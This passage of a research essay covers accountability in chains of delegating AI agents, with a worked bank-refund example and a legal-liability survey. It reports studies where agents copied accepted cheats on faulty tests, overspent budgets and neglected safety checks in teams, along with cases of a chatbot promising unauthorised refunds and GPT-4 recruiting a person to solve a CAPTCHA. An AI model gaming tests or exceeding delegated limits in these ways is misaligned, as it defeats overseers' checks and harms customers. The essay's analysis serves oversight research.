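Ye and Tan tested their budget rule on 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence. The budgets the orchestrator handed out never added up to more than the total, but the overspending agent shows that an agent could still spend more than its budget. In a separate test on 70 programming problems, agents with limits used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them. They also solved fewer of the problems (52.9% against 60.0%), but the sample is too small to tell whether the limits caused a real loss or the difference was due to chance.

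Muruaga's tests are synthetic and Ye and Tan's are small laboratory trials, so none of this is evidence from everyday use. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably let a person trace an agent's actions to a human, keep them within what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. They consider the main unsolved problems to be enforcing limits while agents are working and limiting what many permitted actions can add up to.

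### Who answers in a long chain

Permissions determine what a subagent can do, but not who should notice that a request is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For today's AI agents, the zone covers nearly every request that does not trigger a safety filter or break a standing instruction. Because the zone is so wide, Tomašev and colleagues expect mistaken requests to pass unquestioned down a long chain of agents.

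They want agents to stop and question a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context, or to ask a person to confirm it. They also want tighter control over actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or making a financial trade, than over writing a draft. One obstacle is that language models tend to agree with whoever instructs them, just as junior pilots and doctors may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. Product design is another obstacle, since a Claude Code subagent can take its question only to the agent above it, which may have caused the misunderstanding.

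*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* makes a delegating agent responsible for its subagent, and also requires each subagent to hold its own certificate of competence for the task's level of risk. A chain of agents may take on only tasks that its lowest-rated agent could take on alone. Similarly, under the Pentagon's certification scheme, a prime contractor's certificate does not cover its subcontractors.

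### Shortened instructions

Williamson's model of control loss needs a figure for how much control survives each hand-over. An experimenter could estimate it for AI agents by giving an orchestrator a list of limits and counting how many appear in its briefs to subagents. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* summarises earlier tests by Rahul Baxi that provide some indirect evidence. Baxi gave nine models instructions at five levels of compression, and scored separately whether the models obeyed the constraints and whether their answers were accurate.

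The models broke the most constraints when instructions were of medium length, around 27 words, and did better when they were shorter or longer. This pattern appeared in 97.5% of 81 test conditions. Compliance with constraints also suffered 2.9 times as much as accuracy. An orchestrator's brief is a shortened version of a longer conversation, so a subagent could produce accurate work from it while breaking a rule, and the user could not tell from the accuracy that this had happened. But the test involved no hand-over between agents, so it does not show how well orchestrators choose what to keep.

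### When every subagent leaves the check to another

A limit can also fail after it has reached every agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In each team, a manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each of eight coders that could not message one another.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.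 The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up to reduce cost.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A good result for a model working alone, or for a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

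The agents still knew about the safety goal after the hand-over. But the teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate that these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The calculation also relies on another Claude model to classify each agent's actions from the transcripts.

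Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had coders review one another's work, had the manager review it, told reviewers to look for safety problems, and told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Similarly, Rydon, Harley and Studio E each had a duty covering the whole wall at Grenfell, and none of them checked it.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more, while the lead did the testing and fixing.

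This complicates the case for attenuation. Giving each subagent only what its own part requires limits the damage it can do, but it can also leave no agent able to repair a fault that lies between the parts. At least one subagent needs a scope as wide as the limit it is supposed to protect. The experiment used only Anthropic models, two Anthropic researchers were among its authors, and its coding teams had only one layer of subagents.

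### When a subagent sees the rule broken

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, studied a rule against cheating that every agent had in its own instructions. The agents solved programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI models.

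Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated often gave the acceptance as their reason. Without any example of cheating, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when not told.

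When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still copied the method. Agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. An orchestrator that shares its subagents' work should therefore remove breaches from the record, since marking them as wrong may not be enough.

In one experiment, warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. One act of cheating led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. For a company with many subagents, an automatic check that wrongly passes one breach may do more harm than the breach itself.

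The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how a breach spreads than of how often one begins.

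The habit carried over to new work in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier, compared with 32% if their first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. A subagent started without the earlier conversation may not receive the user's limits, but a bad example in that conversation also influences it much less.

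## The rules applied to one chain of AI agents

Suppose a bank in Dublin lets AI agents settle complaints. A customer writes that a cash machine in Lisbon took €400 from her account but gave her no money, and she encloses a handwritten note from the shopkeeper next door. The bank's agent, the orchestrator, starts two subagents. The accounts subagent checks her transactions. The documents subagent needs the note translated, so it calls an agent run by a translation company. That agent cannot read the handwriting and hires a freelance translator.

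The bank sets three limits. Refunds may not exceed €500 in total, customer data must stay in systems the bank has approved, and the bank must be able to inspect every action. The orchestrator and both subagents can issue refunds.

### Copying the limits

Contractors pass the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause down to subcontractors word for word. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a software equivalent, a digital token that travels with the task. The bank signs the first entry, which sets out what the agents may do, how much they may spend, how many times they may pass the task on, and when the permission expires. Each agent that delegates the task adds a signed entry naming the recipient and the purpose. Software that checks the token rejects it if any entry grants broader permissions than an earlier one.

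The token would keep the data rule from being lost when the documents subagent writes to the translation company. But copying does not suit the refund limit. If the orchestrator and both subagents each hold a copy of the €500 limit, together they can pay €1,500 without any of them breaking it. They could also overpay by mistake, because the customer would receive €1,200 if each agent concluded that she was owed her €400 and paid it.

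Prakash's token has this weakness. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the ceiling applies to each token and is not a running balance, so other software has to add up the payments.

Copied terms also weaken outside the bank. Under A2A, a common protocol that agents use to communicate, an agent declares its own identity and nothing verifies it, so the documents subagent may not be dealing with the real translation company. The translator has no software that checks tokens, so she learns of the data rule only if the company puts it in her contract.

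### Dividing the refund limit or counting it once

The bank can divide the €500, giving €400 to the accounts subagent, €100 to the orchestrator and nothing to the documents subagent. The agents then stay within the total even if they never communicate. But if the cash machine also charged a €20 fee, the accounts subagent cannot refund the fee until the orchestrator hands over part of its share.

Alternatively, the bank's payment system can keep one balance of €500 and subtract every refund from it, whichever agent asks. This is more flexible, but two agents may read the balance at the same moment, see €500 and each pay €400. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this kind of error with limits on the cost of running agents. Agents sharing a counter overspent in all 30 trials when several could use it at once, and in none of 30 when a lock made them take turns. Khan also collected 63 confirmed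 reports of agents exceeding their budgets. They show that the problem recurs but not how common it is, because Khan chose projects partly for having such reports.

Even with a correct count of refunds, a lost message can cause a double payment. Suppose the accounts subagent sends a €400 refund and gets no reply. After a minute, the software treats the payment as failed and restores the €400 to the balance. The orchestrator then pays the customer, the first payment goes through after all, and she has €800. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the €400 reserved until the payment system provides proof of what happened, and writing it off if no proof arrives. The customer may therefore wait for money she is owed. Zhu and Wang also show that agents that cannot communicate with one another can safely keep spending only if each already has its own share of the balance. A bank that sends all refunds through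 one payment system can count centrally.

Neither method stops an agent from promising money. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* recounts how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund that its chatbot had promised, contrary to the airline's published policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. If the bank's agent writes to the customer offering €800, the bank may have to pay even if it blocks payments above €500, so it also needs a check on outgoing messages.

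### Binding whoever handles the data

GSA's clause for language models applies to whoever handles the data. The bank could likewise keep the shopkeeper's note in an approved system and release it only to companies that have accepted the bank's data terms. This would stop the documents subagent from sending the note to the first translation website it finds. A company that only quotes a price per page would not receive the note and would have no obligations under the terms.

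The rule is weakest once a person has read the note. The translator might paste her transcription into a public chatbot to get a first draft, and customer data would then leave the approved systems even though every agent had obeyed its limits. The bank could show her the note on a web page that blocks downloads, but she could still photograph the screen. Software that can't read the handwriting also can't find the customer's name to blank it out first. The rule also doesn't prevent excessive refunds, since an agent can overpay without handling any of the protected documents.

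### Notice before a new party joins

The notice period that EU rules give banks is too long for the documents subagent, so the bank would have to approve a list of translation companies beforehand. The bank's software would block any other company until a staff member approved it, and silence would count as a refusal.

A notice period is more practical for the translator, because the company needs time to find her anyway. The contract could require the company to tell the bank before using anyone outside an agreed pool of freelancers. This keeps an unknown person from seeing the note only if the company gives notice, and it may not, since the bank has no independent way of learning whom the company hired. Bank staff who receive hundreds of these notices may also start approving them unread.

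### Direct inspection

The bank can record everything within its own systems. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every hand-over between agents, covering which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. This record would show whether the documents subagent passed on the data rule.

The translation company keeps its own records, so the bank needs a contractual right to audit them. Prakash's token has an optional final entry for the result and cost of the work. The bank could refuse to pay the company if that entry is missing. For the translator's work, the bank might get only the translation, an invoice and a log from the web page she used.

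Keeping records can also break the data rule. If the company's log contains the full text of the note, customer data is in a system the bank may not have approved. Somebody then has to read the records. Kolt notes that an agent's written reasoning can be too long for a user to follow and may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. A list of payments and messages is therefore better evidence than the agent's explanation of them.

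### A depth limit

Spain limits how many times firms may subcontract building work. In the example, the task changes hands three times, from the orchestrator to the documents subagent, then to the company's agent, then to the translator. A limit of three hand-overs would stop the translator from passing the note to a cheaper freelancer, and a limit of two would exclude the translator too.

Software can count hand-overs only between agents that use the token, so it would miss a task that the company's agent emailed to a person. Kolt cites OpenAI's account of researchers who used GPT-4 to recruit a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. He also cites a warning that an agent forbidden to do something might persuade a person to do it.

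A strict limit could also lower the quality of the decision. If the company's agent may not hire anyone, it might guess at the handwriting, and the bank would settle the complaint based on that guess. A member of the bank's staff could approve the translator as an exception, much as the architects can approve exceptions on a Spanish building site.

### A named responsible person

The bank could name its head of complaints as the person responsible for the whole chain, much as British rules made a TSB executive responsible for outsourcing. This would avoid the kind of overlapping duties found in the Grenfell refurbishment. In software, every permission could include the manager's name and the date of approval.

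But as Blycha and colleagues observe, the manager is liable for what the agents do without being there when they do it. They argue that one agent working at machine speed is already more than a person can supervise, and the manager must also answer for any agents it creates in turn. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

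It is more reasonable to hold the manager responsible for the refund limit, the list of approved companies and the tests than for each refund. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) supports this approach. When an agent deletes a company's live system, the paper traces the deletion to permissions that a person defined and a deployment that a person authorised. The manager cannot set permissions inside the translation company, so the contract should require that company to name a responsible person too.

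### Liability at the top

If the bank stays responsible for everything it delegates, the customer can claim from the bank without knowing that the translation company exists, and the bank has a reason to pay for the other safeguards.

The bank may not be able to recover its loss. A&O Shearman's *AI liability: no regulation, no caselaw, no problem for English law* describes a "squeezed middle" of firms that are liable to their customers but cannot pass that liability back to their suppliers. Suppose a leak of the note and others like it costs the bank €50,000, and the translation company's terms cap its liability at its €60 fee. The bank bears the other €49,940. Being liable also does not help the bank detect faults, and if small overpayments cost less to absorb than to trace, the bank may leave the fault in place.

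### Subagents and subcontractors

Unlike a subcontractor, the bank's accounts subagent cannot be held liable for a loss. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) notes that a human agent who exceeds their authority can be personally liable, which lets the principal share or shift the loss. With an AI agent, the law must move the duty to someone else, such as the company that deploys it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

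Threats and rewards also work badly on software. Kolt explains that an AI agent need not care about money, and that programming it to care would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. He adds that AI agents often fail more through incompetence than disloyalty. Fining the company's agent would not have made it better at reading the handwriting.

The bank can control a subagent in ways that no principal can control a subcontractor. Its payment system can block any refund above €500, and its staff can read the subagents' logs without an audit clause. In an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Desai and Riedl describe such technical constraints as arguably stronger than the discipline that law imposes on human agents. But a program cannot easily check whether the accounts subagent judged the complaint fairly.

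The comparison fully applies again to the translation company. The company sets its own agent's permissions, keeps the logs on its own servers, and may have reason to hide a leak or the name of a cheap freelancer. It can also sign a contract, lose a customer and pay damages. The bank therefore needs the audit rights, notice terms and data clauses that the Pentagon and banking regulators use, and these can fail here for the same reasons as they do there.

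The translator can sign, refuse, ask questions and be sued. But she earns perhaps €30 for work that could expose her to a claim for thousands, so the threat of a lawsuit may be both ineffective and unfair. Medsker and Virmani argue that systems sold as autonomous often rely on hidden human workers who end up exposed to liability. Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking algorithmic management to stress and poorer jobs, and conclude that delegation from AI to people does not yet account for workers' welfare. Kolt asks whether AI agents should be entitled to appoint human subagents at all.

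*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how American law can hold those who hire people liable for their own negligence, either in supervision or in hiring, which means choosing someone without reasonable checks. A company whose agent hired the cheapest available translator in two seconds might struggle to show it had made any checks.

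### Who is liable, according to lawyers

When the documents subagent placed its order, it probably accepted the translation company's standard terms, which nobody at the bank had read. Hoffman, a contracts scholar, notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted in 49 US states, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. According to the act's official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

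Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, rejects contract as the framework for agreements between language models when those agreements are disconnected from human intent. He argues that words with no intention behind them may mean no more than clouds that happen to spell out a sentence. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, also refer to people's mental states. He would still enforce an agreement in which two people chose in advance to be bound by a model's output.

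Hoffman accepts much of this as theory but thinks real disputes will fall between Toomey's two cases. The bank and the translation company each authorised an agent, but neither authorised this particular order. Hoffman replies that if courts refused to enforce such orders, companies could escape their obligations by blaming their agents. The reply is persuasive here because the translation company has done the work and expects payment.

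It is less comforting about terms the bank would never have accepted. In a scenario Hoffman wrote with Bridget McCormack, a misconfigured purchasing agent accepts a harmful indemnity clause across 12,000 orders in one weekend, and on Monday the staff receive the goods and pay the invoices as usual. A principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act can ratify the act, or adopt it as its own, including terms the principal never saw. If the bank uses the translation, the company could argue that the bank has ratified the order.

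English lawyers have mostly left that question aside. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in final form in 2026, excludes the formation of contracts by AI, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes. The taskforce expects existing contract and tort law to cover most cases of harm, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. In many commercial situations, the taskforce thinks the chain of contracts will be the most important framework, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. Toomey doubts that model, although the taskforce has in mind contracts between companies.

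The final statement covers non-delegable duties in more detail than the draft. A party cannot discharge such a duty simply by giving the work to someone else. If the bank owed the customer a duty of this kind, it could not defend itself by blaming the translation company or its own software.

American lawyers largely agree that liability falls on companies and people, as Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) says, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* regards the allocation among them as unsettled. A supplier may be directly liable. PYMNTS describes a case in which a court let discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) similarly suggests that a firm providing a purchasing agent could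 legally be its customer's agent. So if the bank had bought its complaints agent from a software company, it might have a claim against that company.

Others think that agency law fits badly because it was built for two parties. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, finds that agency law lacks the tools to deal with developers but would adapt it. Kolt warns that a principal could reduce its liability by controlling its agent less, because liability can depend on how much control the principal has. He suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. For a wrong refund or a leak by the documents subagent, the bank meets both tests. For a leak by the translator, the company was better placed to prevent it, but the bank can more easily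 pay.

Tort law can apply without a contract between the parties. *Acting with AI* (2026) would have courts examine how much the user authorised and controlled, with the full log of the agent's messages and actions as the main evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, courts will presume a defect if a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so a customer who lost only money could not rely on it.

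Srinivasan doubts that existing tort doctrines can handle agents that choose one another. Product liability for assembled goods assumes that somebody selected the parts, but here the documents subagent selected the translation company as it worked. Holding several wrongdoers jointly liable requires evidence of what each contributed, which is missing if nobody logged the hand-overs. Among other solutions, she proposes a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. The developer would be the bank if it built its own agent. If the bank bought the agent, the seller would be presumed primarily responsible, even though the bank had set the refund limit and approved the list of translation companies.
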